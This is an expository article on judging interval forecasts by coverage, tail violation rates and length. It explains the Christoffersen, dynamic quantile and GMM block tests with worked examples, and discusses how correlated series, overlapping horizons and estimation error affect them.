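# Judging interval forecasts by coverage, tail violations and length when the series are correlated

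## What an interval forecast claims and how a set of forecasts is scored

An interval forecast, or prediction interval, gives a lower and an upper bound for a future outcome and the probability that the outcome will fall between them. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) note in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that the Global Energy Forecasting Competition, the M5 competition on retail sales and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub all asked contributors for such ranges. A single-number forecast doesn't show how far off it may be. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) gives the example of a sales manager who wants one target figure for demand but still has to decide how much stock to make, weighing storage costs against lost orders. Evaluating interval forecasts means checking the stated probability against what happened. This is harder when the forecasts cover many series that move together in response to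 the same events, such as the stocks in one market.

### One interval

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability that tomorrow's return on a stock (the percentage change in its price) will fall between −3.0% and +3.1%. This interval is 6.1 percentage points long, about the average length that Barigozzi and Hallin (2019) report in *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities* for 90% intervals on large US stocks from 2006 to 2013, a period that includes the financial crisis.

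The forecaster claims that, given everything known this evening, tomorrow's return has a 90% chance of landing in that range. If the return turns out to be −4%, the claim may still have been right, since it allowed for a miss one time in ten. As Chatfield explains, a prediction interval like this one brackets a future value that is still random when the forecast is made, while a confidence interval brackets a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the stock's long-run average return. Ten more years of data would narrow a confidence interval for the average return a good deal but would hardly narrow tomorrow's prediction interval, because most of the uncertainty about tomorrow's return comes from tomorrow's news.

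The stated probability is the nominal coverage, written $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of a miss. A 90% interval has $\alpha = 0.1$. Many ranges can hold 90% of the probability, and the usual way to choose one is by quantiles. The quantile at level 0.05 is the value that the outcome falls below with probability 5%. An equal-tailed interval runs from the quantile at level $\alpha/2$ to the quantile at level $1-\alpha/2$, so an equal-tailed 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The forecaster in the example therefore claims a 5% chance of a return below −3.0% and a 5% chance of one above +3.1%.

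Other forecasters report the shortest interval that holds the required probability. The two rules give the same interval for a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, but can give very different ones for a lopsided distribution. If a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the equal-tailed 90% interval runs from about 0.05 to 3.00 hours and the shortest from 0 to 2.30. Both cover 90% of outcomes, but every miss of the shortest interval lies above it. So only equal-tailed intervals should be expected to split their misses evenly between the two sides. An evaluator who sees just the label "90%" cannot tell which rule the forecaster followed. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) traces much of the difficulty of ranking interval forecasts to this ambiguity.

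### The out-of-sample exercise and the grid of hits

One outcome can neither confirm nor refute a 90% claim, so evaluators repeat the forecast many times on historical data. They pick a date inside the record, fit the method on data up to that date only, and produce an interval for the next day. They look up the actual return and note whether it fell inside the interval. Then they move forward one day, update the fit with the new observation, and repeat until the record ends. The number of forecast dates is $M$.

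The record for each forecast is a single digit. Write $y_{it}$ for the outcome of series $i$ at date $t$, and $L_{it}$ and $U_{it}$ for the bounds issued the day before. The hit indicator is

$$H_{it} = 1 \text{ if } L_{it} \le y_{it} \le U_{it}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The restriction to past data matters because a method nearly always looks better on the data used to build it. Chatfield points out that true forecast errors typically have a larger variance, often much larger, than a model's errors on the data it was fitted to. The forecaster may have picked the wrong model, or conditions may have changed since it was fitted. Intervals whose width is based on the fitting errors therefore tend to be too narrow.

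Researchers often call the exercise "pseudo-out-of-sample" because nobody issued these forecasts at the time. The rule that each forecast uses only past data can be broken in small ways. Barigozzi and Hallin applied the exercise over 1,948 trading days, but they chose the number of common factors in their model (the shared forces that drive all the stocks) once, from the full record. Using later data here probably had only a minor effect, but a strict exercise would have made that choice from past data.

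The results for $n$ series over the same $M$ dates form a panel, a grid with one row per series and one column per date. Barigozzi and Hallin's panel of 90 stocks has 175,320 cells. Here is an invented grid for 90% intervals on four stocks over six days.

| Series | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Coverage of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
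| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/6 = 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4/6 = 67% |
| Coverage on the day | 4/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 18/24 = 75% |

Suppose the market fell sharply on day 4 and all four returns dropped below their lower bounds, while the other two misses, B on day 2 and D on day 5, were above their upper bounds. Averaging along a row gives the coverage of one series, $C_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_t H_{it}$. Averaging down a column gives the coverage on one date, and averaging all $n \times M$ cells gives the overall coverage, here 75%. Without day 4, overall coverage would be 18 out of 20, exactly the nominal 90%, so that one day accounts for the whole shortfall.

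Published tables usually boil such a grid, and the bounds behind it, down to four numbers:

- Coverage: the share of outcomes inside their intervals, which should be near $1-\alpha$ (75% in the grid).
- Upper violation rate: the share of outcomes above the upper bound, near $\alpha/2$ for a good equal-tailed interval (2/24, or 8.3%).
- Lower violation rate: the share of outcomes below the lower bound, with the same target (4/24, or 16.7%).
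- Average length: the mean of $U_{it} - L_{it}$, in the units of the series, for which no target exists.

Coverage, the lower violation rate and the upper violation rate add up to 100%, so any two determine the third. Neither these rates nor interval length measures how badly an interval missed. If both fall below the interval, returns of −3.1% and −20% each count as one lower violation. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) therefore adds the size of the misses to coverage and width. It builds 90% intervals, with 5% in each tail, for inflation figures that statistical agencies later revise.

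Average coverage can also be close to the nominal level when coverage on individual types of series is not. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, a general-purpose forecasting model from Google, with classical methods on nine kinds of simulated series. Averaged over all nine, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered between 80.2% and 83.4% of outcomes at every series length in the study. But no method, including TimesFM-3, gave reliable 80% intervals on all nine. On the series with an abrupt structural break, the classical methods covered 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes, because the break inflated their variance estimates and widened their intervals.

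Column averages can also mislead. *Forecasting with Bayesian Grouped Random Effects in Panel Data* (2020) defines coverage as the share of units whose intervals contain the realized value at a single date. That is a sensible measure for thousands of households with unrelated outcomes, but for the four stocks above it would give 100% on day 3 and 0% on day 4.

### Dependence along a row and down a column

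Series B and D have the same coverage, 67%, but B's misses fall on days 2 and 4 and D's on days 4 and 5. Two adjacent misses in six days do not prove that anything is wrong. But if D's misses kept arriving in runs over several hundred days, its intervals would be flawed even if their average coverage were exactly 90%, because the chance of a miss right after another would be well above 10%, and a forecaster who had just seen a miss should have widened the next interval. Correlation between the hits of one series at different dates is called serial dependence.

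Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work had checked only average coverage, known as unconditional coverage, and set out a framework for testing coverage conditional on what the forecaster knew. Diebold (2018), in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, states that the 0-1 sequence of hits for one-step-ahead intervals must have the right mean and be independent over time. But five-day-ahead forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday share four days of news, so their hits may be correlated even when both intervals are right. For a horizon of $h$ steps, Askanazi and colleagues allow dependence up to $h-1$ steps apart.

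*Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) evaluates 68% intervals from a standard type of macroeconomic model and finds coverage close to 68% for every variable and horizon. But the interest rate forecasts often fail the test for independence because their misses cluster.

Day 4 shows the other kind of dependence, cross-sectional dependence, which is correlation between different series at the same date. It usually comes from a common shock such as a market-wide fall. It does not by itself count against the forecaster, because four intervals can each have the correct coverage probability every day and still miss together. D's miss on day 4 was public before the forecaster issued D's interval for day 5, and a good method would have used it. But nobody could have used A's miss on day 4 to adjust B's interval for that same day.

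Cross-sectional dependence does change joint coverage, the chance that all the intervals hold at once. Four correct 90% intervals all hold on about 66% of days if the series are independent, and on 90% of days if they always hit and miss together. Chatfield similarly warns that, for a year of monthly sales forecasts, separate 95% intervals don't give the probability that at least one month's sales will fall outside its interval. That probability would be 46% if the twelve months were independent.

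It changes the value of an average too, since four stocks that miss together provide less information than four that miss separately.

### The statistical terms

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (in step). The hit correlation $\rho$ applies this to the hits of two series on the same date. When both series have miss probability $\alpha$,

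$$P(\text{both miss}) = \alpha^2 + \rho\,\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

Two 90% intervals both miss on 1% of days at $\rho = 0$, on 3.7% at $\rho = 0.3$ and on 10% at $\rho = 1$. Here $\rho$ is the correlation of the hits, which differs from the correlation of the returns.

The standard error of an average is how far the average typically falls from its true value just because the sample is finite. For $N$ independent hits from correct intervals it equals $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/N}$, which is 3 percentage points for 100 forecasts at the 90% level and about 6 for the 24 cells of the grid. The grid's 75% is 15 points below nominal, or roughly two and a half standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence against the intervals if the 24 hits were independent, as the formula assumes, but independence is hard to believe given day 4.

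A hypothesis test turns such comparisons into a decision rule. It starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim such as "the true coverage is 90%", and fixes in advance a set of results extreme enough to reject that claim. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing I*, work through the case of a coin, which has the same 0-1 structure as a row of hits. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the rule is to reject it if ten flips give two heads or fewer, or eight or more. A fair coin produces such a count 11% of the time. This probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is the size of the test. (Where the null hypothesis allows several possibilities, StatLect's *Hypothesis testing* defines size as the largest such probability.)

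Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how far that hypothesis is from the truth. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, Orloff and Bloom's rule rejects the null hypothesis in only 18% of experiments, and at 70% heads in 38%. More flips would raise the power, so a failure to reject may mean only that the sample was too small.

The size of 11% also depends on the flips being independent. Suppose someone flips a fair coin once and writes the result down ten times. The count of heads is then always 0 or 10, and the test rejects at both counts, so it rejects a fair coin every time. Ten stocks that always hit or miss together would produce the same kind of record on any one day.

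## Coverage frequency and the tests for one series

Each row of the grid is one series, with a hit indicator $H_t$ for each of $M$ forecast dates and empirical coverage $\hat{c}$. If every interval has its claimed coverage and the hits are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with $M$ trials and miss probability $\alpha$. The standard error of $\hat{c}$ is then $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/M}$, or 3 percentage points for 100 forecasts with 90% intervals.

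### How much 100 forecasts can show

Correct 90% intervals miss ten times on average in 100 forecasts, but the count ranges from 5 to 16 in about 96% of samples. A test that rejects the 90% claim after 4 or fewer misses, or after 17 or more, therefore has a size of 4.4%.

Suppose the true coverage is 85%, so that the miss rate is 15% instead of the claimed 10%. The chance of 17 or more misses in 100 forecasts is then only 33%, so the test fails to reject these flawed intervals in two samples out of three. Its power rises to a little over 60% with 250 forecasts, about a year of trading days, and to about 90% with 500. An empirical coverage of 88% on 100 forecasts is compatible with a true coverage from about 80% to 93%.

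The problem is worse at high nominal levels because misses are rare. Correct 99% intervals miss an average of 2.5 times in 250 days, and in 8% of such samples they never miss. So even 250 days without a miss is not enough evidence, at the 5% level, that 99% intervals are too wide.

### The test of unconditional coverage

Rather than look up binomial tables, researchers usually compute one of two statistics. Let $n_1$ be the number of hits and $n_0$ the number of misses. If the hits are independent and the true coverage is $c$, the probability of the observed sequence is $c^{n_1}(1-c)^{n_0}$, its likelihood. The likelihood is highest at $c = \hat{c}$, and the likelihood-ratio statistic measures how far it drops at the nominal value:

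$$LR_{uc} = 2\left[n_1 \ln\frac{\hat{c}}{1-\alpha} + n_0 \ln\frac{1-\hat{c}}{\alpha}\right].$$

The Pearson statistic squares the distance from nominal coverage, measured in standard errors:

$$X^2 = \frac{M\,(\hat{c} - (1-\alpha))^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} .$$

When the null hypothesis is true and $M$ is large, both statistics follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A variable with this distribution exceeds 3.84 with a probability of 5%, so each test rejects at the 5% level when its statistic is above 3.84. *Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) describes the Pearson form as a local expansion of the likelihood ratio, so the two nearly agree when $\hat{c}$ is close to nominal. The tests can still reach different decisions when the statistics are near 3.84. For 16 misses in 100, the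 Pearson statistic is 4.00 and the likelihood ratio is 3.45, so only the Pearson test rejects.

### Testing whether misses come in runs

Neither formula depends on the order of the hits, so a sequence with ten misses in a row gets the same score as one with ten scattered misses. Christoffersen argued that most earlier work had implicitly assumed forecast errors with constant variance, even for data that clearly violated the assumption.

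Christoffersen's condition is that the chance of a hit equals $1-\alpha$ at every date, given all earlier hits and misses. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the condition is equivalent to hits being independent over time, each with probability $1-\alpha$.

The Markov test checks the order by asking whether today's result changes the odds for tomorrow. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of times that result $a$ on one day was followed by result $b$ on the next, with 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The estimated chance of a hit is $\hat{p}_0 = n_{01}/(n_{00}+n_{01})$ after a miss and $\hat{p}_1 = n_{11}/(n_{10}+n_{11})$ after a hit. If the hits are independent, the two chances are equal, and the best single estimate is $\hat{p} = (n_{01}+n_{11})/(M-1)$. The test compares the likelihoods with and without this restriction:

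$$LR_{ind} = 2\left[\,n_{00}\ln\frac{1-\hat{p}_0}{1-\hat{p}} + n_{01}\ln\frac{\hat{p}_0}{\hat{p}} + n_{10}\ln\frac{1-\hat{p}_1}{1-\hat{p}} + n_{11}\ln\frac{\hat{p}_1}{\hat{p}}\,\right].$$

This statistic also has one degree of freedom. It doesn't use the nominal coverage, so intervals that cover 70% of outcomes instead of 90% can pass if their misses are scattered. The combined test's null hypothesis fixes both $p_0$ and $p_1$ at the nominal level $1-\alpha$, which gives two degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99.

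In an invented record of 100 daily forecasts with 90% intervals, the misses fall on day 9, days 31 to 33, day 52, days 70 to 73, day 88 and days 95 to 96. There are 12 misses, so the empirical coverage is 88%. The 99 pairs of adjacent days break down as follows.

| | Next day a miss | Next day a hit | Chance of a miss next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a miss (12 days) | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| After a hit (87 days) | 6 | 81 | 7% |

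The three tests give these results.

| Test | Statistic | Critical value (5%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional coverage | 0.42 (Pearson form 0.44) | 3.84 | 0.52 |
| Independence | 12.83 | 3.84 | 0.0003 |
| Combined | 13.29 | 5.99 | 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large when the null hypothesis is true. The record's average coverage looks fine, but the chance of a miss right after another miss was one half, and the forecaster had not adjusted enough for this.

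The combined statistic is slightly more than the sum of the two above it because day 1 has no preceding day. The independence test therefore uses 99 transitions, and the coverage part has to use the same 99 days, which raises it from 0.42 to 0.47. Dumitrescu and colleagues trace a disagreement in the literature to this detail. Earlier simulation studies used all $M$ days in one likelihood and $M-1$ in the other, and concluded that the combined test rejects correct forecasts too often. The mismatch adds only 0.2 to the statistic if day 1 is a hit, but 4.6 if it is a miss, which is most of the critical value.

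### A constant-width interval when volatility changes

Christoffersen's framework was built for cases where an interval's average coverage hides differences between calm and turbulent periods. Suppose a return has a standard deviation of 1% on calm days, which make up 80% of the record, and 2.5% on turbulent days. A forecaster ignores the difference and always issues the interval ±2.18%. The interval covers 97% of calm days and 62% of turbulent ones, for an average of 90%.

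The unconditional test cannot detect a problem here, however long the record. But calm and turbulent days tend to come in long spells. If adjacent days nearly always belong to the same spell, the chance of a miss is 30% after a miss and 8% after a hit. The independence test can detect this difference, given enough data.

Dumitrescu and colleagues simulated realistic daily returns, with volatility that rises and falls in clusters, and forecast a one-sided 95% bound on losses from the previous 250 days of returns. This method reacts slowly to changes in volatility. The unconditional test rejected the forecasts in 23% of 250-day samples but only 13% of 1,500-day samples. In the long samples, average coverage was close to nominal, and the remaining flaw was that violations clustered. The combined test did better, but it still rejected the forecasts in only 34% of 250-day samples and 50% of 1,500-day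 samples.

### The forecaster who passes without forecasting

In a second hard case, forecasts that carry no information about the series produce an ideal hit sequence. Each day a forecaster draws a random number and issues an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity with probability 0.9, and otherwise a single point, such as a return of exactly 7%. The unbounded interval always contains the outcome, and the point practically never does. Hits are therefore independent and each occurs with probability 0.9, as Christoffersen's condition requires, so no test that uses only the hit sequence can tell this forecaster from an ideal one.

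Interval length exposes the trick immediately. A test that uses the forecast itself as evidence would also expose it, because anyone who sees today's interval knows whether it will hit. The chance of a hit given the interval is therefore 100% or 0%, not 90%. The forecaster satisfies conditional coverage only with respect to past hits, which contain much less information than everything known on the forecast date.

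Some real methods come closer to this forecaster than one might expect. Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the sizes of past forecast errors. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, describe a software package whose methods include an adaptive version. It keeps a working miss level $a_t$, builds the next interval for that level, and then corrects the level:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

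where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of correction. A miss lowers the level and so widens the next interval. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and a starting level of 0.1, three misses in a row push the level to −0.035. No finite interval corresponds to a negative miss level, so the method issues an unbounded one. Each hit then raises the level by just 0.005, so the intervals stay unbounded for about a week of daily forecasts. A level above 1 gives an empty interval, which always misses.

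These extreme intervals are part of what guarantees the method's long-run coverage. Adding up the corrections over $M$ dates gives

$$\text{share of misses} - \alpha = \frac{a_1 - a_{M+1}}{\gamma M}.$$

Unbounded intervals always cover the outcome and empty ones never do, so the level cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1, and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $M$ grows. Because the argument assumes nothing about the forecasting model, good average coverage from such a method is weak evidence that the underlying forecasts are good. The guarantee holds for one-step forecasts, and Wang and Girolimetto note that nobody has established it for the multi-step version in their package. They also stress that long-run calibration does not imply the right coverage at each date or in every part of the record.

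### Dependence that the Markov test misses

The Markov test compares each day with the day before and does not check for longer patterns. In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) studied intraday returns on futures for the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. They found Christoffersen's Markov approach inappropriate for these returns, whose volatility follows a daily cycle.

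The test can fail to detect a cycle. Suppose a forecaster issues eight hourly interval forecasts a day, always of the same width, and misses 45% of the time in the volatile first hour and 5% of the time in the other seven. Average coverage is exactly 90%. The chance of a miss is 7.5% straight after a miss and 10.3% straight after a hit, and reliably detecting such a small difference would take several thousand forecasts. But the chance of a miss eight hours after a miss is 27.5%, nearly three times the nominal rate. Clements and Taylor instead used a regression on indicators for the position in the cycle, and a modified Markov test for dependence at a lag of one full cycle.

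The regression idea extends to any information available on the forecast date. Engle and Manganelli, in *CAViaR*, start from the criterion that the probability of a miss must be independent of all past information, and introduce the dynamic quantile test to check it. In outline, the evaluator subtracts $\alpha$ from each miss indicator, giving $d_t = (1-H_t) - \alpha$, and regresses $d_t$ on a constant and a set of variables known in advance. These might be recent misses, the interval's bounds, or the day of the week. If the intervals are right, nothing known in advance predicts $d_t$ and every coefficient is zero. With the $d_t$ in a vector $d$ and the $q$ explanatory variables (including the constant) in a matrix $X$, the statistic is

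$$DQ = \frac{d'X(X'X)^{-1}X'd}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

which is approximately chi-squared with $q$ degrees of freedom. The test would catch the random forecaster if the evaluator included an indicator for unbounded intervals.

With only a constant and the previous day's miss as variables, the invented record of 100 days gives $DQ = 22.3$, while the combined likelihood-ratio test gives 13.3. Both tests have the same null hypothesis. Their results differ because correct intervals would have produced only 1.2 expected misses on the 12 days that followed a miss, and the chi-squared approximation is unreliable with so few expected events. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Pham (2012) also find the linear regression awkward for an outcome that can only be 0 or 1. They propose a probit or logit regression, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

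The choice of variables is a weakness of all regression tests. A test with too few variables may leave out the one that matters, and each irrelevant variable adds a degree of freedom and raises the critical value.

### Counting misses in blocks

Dumitrescu and colleagues avoid choosing a particular form of dependence. They cut the record into $K$ blocks of $b$ days and count the misses $y_k$ in each block. If the intervals are right, these counts are independent draws from a binomial distribution with $b$ trials and probability $\alpha$. Their test uses the generalized method of moments (GMM), which checks whether averages that should be zero in theory are close to zero in the data. The simplest version uses two quantities:

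$$P_1(y) = \frac{b\alpha - y}{\sqrt{b\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}}, \qquad P_2(y) = \frac{(y-b\alpha)^2 - (1-2\alpha)(y-b\alpha) - b\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)\sqrt{2b(b-1)}} .$$

$P_1$ averages to zero if the miss rate is right. $P_2$ also depends on how much the counts vary from block to block. Clustered misses fill some blocks and leave others empty, so the counts spread out more than a binomial distribution allows. The statistic is

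$$J = \frac{1}{K}\left[\Big(\sum_k P_1(y_k)\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_k P_2(y_k)\Big)^2\right],$$

with two degrees of freedom. The $P_1$ part on its own is exactly the Pearson statistic for unconditional coverage.

In the simulations with clustered volatility, the GMM test with blocks of 25 days rejected the slow-moving forecasts in 52% of samples of 250 days and 97% of samples of 1,500, much more often than the combined likelihood-ratio test did. The researchers also applied both tests to 250 one-day-ahead 95% intervals for the Nikkei stock index, produced by a linear model they deliberately chose as unsuitable. The likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of 0.34 and the GMM test 0.002.

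The advantage depends on how long the clusters last. The invented record has 1, 3, 5 and 3 misses in its four blocks of 25 days, which is an ordinary spread for a binomial count with a mean of 2.5, and $J$ is 0.51. With blocks of five days, $J$ is 6.77 and the test rejects, because runs of two to four misses stand out in short blocks. Dumitrescu and colleagues recommend 25 days because blocks of 20 to 40 days gave the highest power on their simulated returns, where volatility stayed high for weeks and could fill a long block. An evaluator who tries several block lengths and reports the most striking result no longer has a 5% test.

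The GMM test is also more reliable when misses are rare. For correct one-sided 99% intervals over 250 days, the combined likelihood-ratio test rejected about 1% of the time instead of 5%, and in 8% of samples it could not be computed because there were no misses. The GMM test rejected 5.5% of the time and could always be computed. For any of these tests, an evaluator can replace the chi-squared approximation with simulation by generating thousands of independent hit sequences with hit probability $1-\alpha$, computing the statistic for each, and finding how often it exceeds the observed value. Dumitrescu and colleagues used 9,999 simulated sequences when they compared power, so that no test would look more powerful because its size was wrong.

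### Estimated parameters

All these formulas treat the bounds as given, but the forecaster had to estimate them. Suppose returns are normal with a known mean of zero. A forecaster estimates their standard deviation once, from 250 days of data, and uses that estimate for the next 1,000 forecasts. The estimate is typically off by about 4.5%. If it is 4.5% too low, each of the 1,000 nominal 90% intervals has an 88.4% chance of covering the outcome.

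Estimation error moves the true coverage by about 1.5 percentage points in a typical case, while the standard error for 1,000 independent hits is 0.95 points. The usual test allows only for the standard error, so it rejects about 30% of the time even when the forecaster has the right model.

Whether the rejection is a mistake depends on the question. The intervals as issued don't have 90% coverage, so the rejection is correct for someone who uses them. A researcher who wants to know whether the model is right needs critical values that allow for estimation error, and Dumitrescu and colleagues leave that correction for their GMM test to future research. Frequent re-estimation reduces the problem, because errors from different estimation samples partly cancel over the evaluation period.

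### Forecasts that overlap

Forecasts several steps ahead overlap most when the target is a long-run average. Suppose a researcher has 272 quarters of data on economic growth, roughly the length of the American record since the Second World War, and issues 100 forecasts, one each quarter, of average growth over the following ten years. The 100 outcomes together span 139 quarters, enough for only three ten-year periods that don't overlap.

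If growth in different quarters is independent and normal, and the bounds are correct, the average of these 100 hits is about as precise as the average of six independent ones. Its standard error is around 12 percentage points, rather than the 3 given by the naive formula, which treats the hits as independent. Coverage of 75% for a 90% interval would be five standard errors below nominal by the naive formula, but little more than one by the correct standard error. The combined test would also reject correct intervals nearly every time, because neighbouring ten-year averages share 39 of their 40 quarters and so tend to hit or miss together.

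Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, avoid overlapping forecast periods by moving forward a whole horizon at a time. They fit several methods on 260 days of returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and forecast the average return over the next 20 to 130 days. Their record of 23,535 daily returns over 89 years gives 1,163 trials at 20 days and 178 at 130 days. For a 90% interval, the standard error of the coverage frequency is 0.9 percentage points at 20 days and 2.2 at 130 days.

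Their preferred method, which resamples blocks of past returns, covered 89.9% of outcomes at 20 days and 81.6% at 130. With 178 separate outcomes, the shortfall at 130 days is almost four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. Even these trials are not fully independent, however, because consecutive estimation samples share half their data and volatility persists. A method designed for robustness in long-run forecasting covered 96.1%, but its intervals were nearly twice as wide.

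The study used daily data in place of quarterly economic data because the quarterly series are too short. The same design in quarters, with 260 for estimation and 130 for the outcome, needs 390 quarters for a single trial. The comparison therefore applies to long-run economic forecasts only to the extent that 130 days of stock returns behave like 32 years of growth, and nobody can test that with the existing data.

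At shorter horizons, an evaluator can keep all the forecasts and allow for the overlap. One way is to compute the standard error of $\hat{c}$ with a formula that includes the correlations between nearby hits. Another is to split the $h$-step forecasts into $h$ sequences, each taking every $h$-th date, and run the ordinary tests on each at level $0.05/h$, though both methods reduce the tests' power.

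### Coverage and independence in a macroeconomic study

*Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) evaluates 68% intervals for quarterly forecasts from 1980 to 2013, about 134 dates. It uses three model versions, with either two or five past quarters as predictors. With two past quarters, intervals for the interest rate covered 65% to 76% of outcomes at every horizon. Intervals for output growth and inflation two years ahead covered 81% to 83% of outcomes with two past quarters and 96% to 99% with five, so the study's summary that all coverage is close to 68% is generous.

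For interest rates one quarter ahead, three of the six model versions fail the independence test at the 5% level, with statistics of 7.6, 9.1 and 13.3. At eight quarters all six fail, with statistics from 30 to 58. The evidence that misses cluster comes mainly from the one-quarter failures. The eight-quarter failures add little, because forecasts made in adjacent quarters share seven of their eight quarters.

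Even the independence test results call for some care. The study reports a coverage statistic of 13.3 for one model whose interest rate intervals covered 69% of outcomes. With 134 forecasts and a nominal level of 68%, the likelihood ratio should be about 0.1. The coverage rates and the test statistics cannot both come from the same hits, so it is unclear which hits the independence tests used.

### Rolling local coverage

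A test gives one result for the whole record and does not show when the intervals failed. Recent work therefore often adds rolling coverage, the share of hits among the latest $\ell$ forecasts, recomputed at each date. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, plot it over 100 forecasts for daily bike rentals in Washington, using 80% intervals from three general-purpose forecasting models, including Chronos. For forecasts up to four days ahead, Chronos's intervals covered 79.6% of outcomes overall. But the models' rolling coverage varied with the seasons and fell below 60% in some periods when demand was high and errors were large. If hits were independent, 60% coverage over 100 forecasts would be five standard errors below the nominal 80%.

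To compare methods, Cho and Matteson compute the root mean square of the difference between rolling and nominal coverage across dates. With independent hits and $\ell = 100$, chance alone produces a typical deviation of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/100} = 0.04$, even for a perfect forecaster. Chronos scored 0.079 on the bike data, about twice that. After a correction that widens or narrows its intervals according to the recent volatility of its errors, it scored 0.051, with overall coverage of 82.3%.

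Adaptive conformal prediction guarantees coverage over the long run, but its coverage over shorter periods can still be far from nominal. On the flow of the Colorado River, adaptive conformal intervals around Chronos's forecasts covered 80.4% of outcomes up to four steps ahead, almost exactly the nominal 80%. However, their rolling coverage was typically off by 19 percentage points, compared with 9 for Chronos's own intervals.

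Cho and Matteson describe the measure as a diagnostic of local coverage and do not claim that it estimates coverage given everything the forecaster knew. The measure also depends on the length of the window. If 80% intervals cover only half the outcomes during a 20-day crisis and are correct otherwise, coverage over a 100-day window falls by just 6 points, which is within the range of chance. Coverage over a 20-day window would fall by the full 30 points during the crisis, but its standard error is 9 points, so it would also often drop by chance.

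## Tail violation rates

The tests for one series treat a return of +4% above the interval and a return of −4% below it as the same event, a miss. Recording the side of each miss costs nothing and often shows what went wrong. For series $i$ at date $t$, define

$$V^{U}_{it} = 1 \text{ if } y_{it} > U_{it}, \qquad V^{L}_{it} = 1 \text{ if } y_{it} < L_{it},$$

and set each to 0 otherwise. Every outcome lands inside, above or below its interval, so $H_{it} + V^{U}_{it} + V^{L}_{it} = 1$ for each forecast, which is why coverage and the two violation rates add up to 1 over any row, column or whole grid. Coverage fixes the sum of the two violation rates but leaves their division open.

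### The right coverage in the wrong place

Suppose an outcome has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The correct equal-tailed 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645. A forecaster who wrongly believes the mean is 0.5 issues an interval from −1.34 to 2.34. The outcome falls below this interval with probability 9.0% and above it with probability 1.0%. Coverage is therefore 90.0%, so a test of average coverage cannot detect the error, however long the record. If the outcomes are independent over time, the hits are too, so the independence test cannot detect it either.

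This combination of errors can easily arise in practice because forecasters often set the width from the typical size of their own past errors. If the centre is 0.5 too high, the root mean square error is $\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2} = 1.118$ instead of 1. The half-width then becomes $1.645 \times 1.118 = 1.84$, which brings coverage back to 90%. An interval of the correct length around the same centre would cover only 85.8%.

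The forecaster's interval is 3.68 long, about 12% longer than the correct one. Its interval score, which is the length plus a penalty for misses, is about 11% worse. The risk of a value below the lower bound is nearly twice the 5% that an equal-tailed interval implies, which matters to someone exposed to low outcomes.

### What each pattern points to

The table gives the long-run violation rates that several errors would produce. The outcome is standard normal except in the row for a skewed outcome, where it is exponential.

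| 90% interval | Below | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, equal-tailed | 5.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Centre 0.2 too high, correct width | 7.4% | 89.3% | 3.3% |
| 15% too narrow | 8.1% | 83.8% | 8.1% |
| 15% too wide | 2.9% | 94.1% | 2.9% |
| Mean ± 1.645 standard deviations, skewed outcome | 0% | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Split of 9% and 1% by design | 9.0% | 90.0% | 1.0% |

A misplaced centre raises one violation rate and lowers the other. A small shift barely changes coverage because the two changes nearly cancel. Moving the centre up by 0.2 lowers coverage by only 0.7 points but makes lower violations more than twice as common as upper ones. An error in the spread moves both rates in the same direction.

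A symmetric interval also produces lopsided misses when the distribution is skewed, meaning that one tail is longer than the other. The three rates cannot distinguish skewness from a misplaced centre, but the interval's midpoint can help. In the central example, 69% of outcomes fall below the midpoint of 0.5, so the centre is clearly too high. For the exponential waiting time with a mean of one hour, a symmetric 90% interval around the true median of 0.69 hours has all its misses above it, yet half the outcomes fall on each side of the midpoint. That interval is centred correctly on the median, and its misses are lopsided because the forecaster assumed symmetry.

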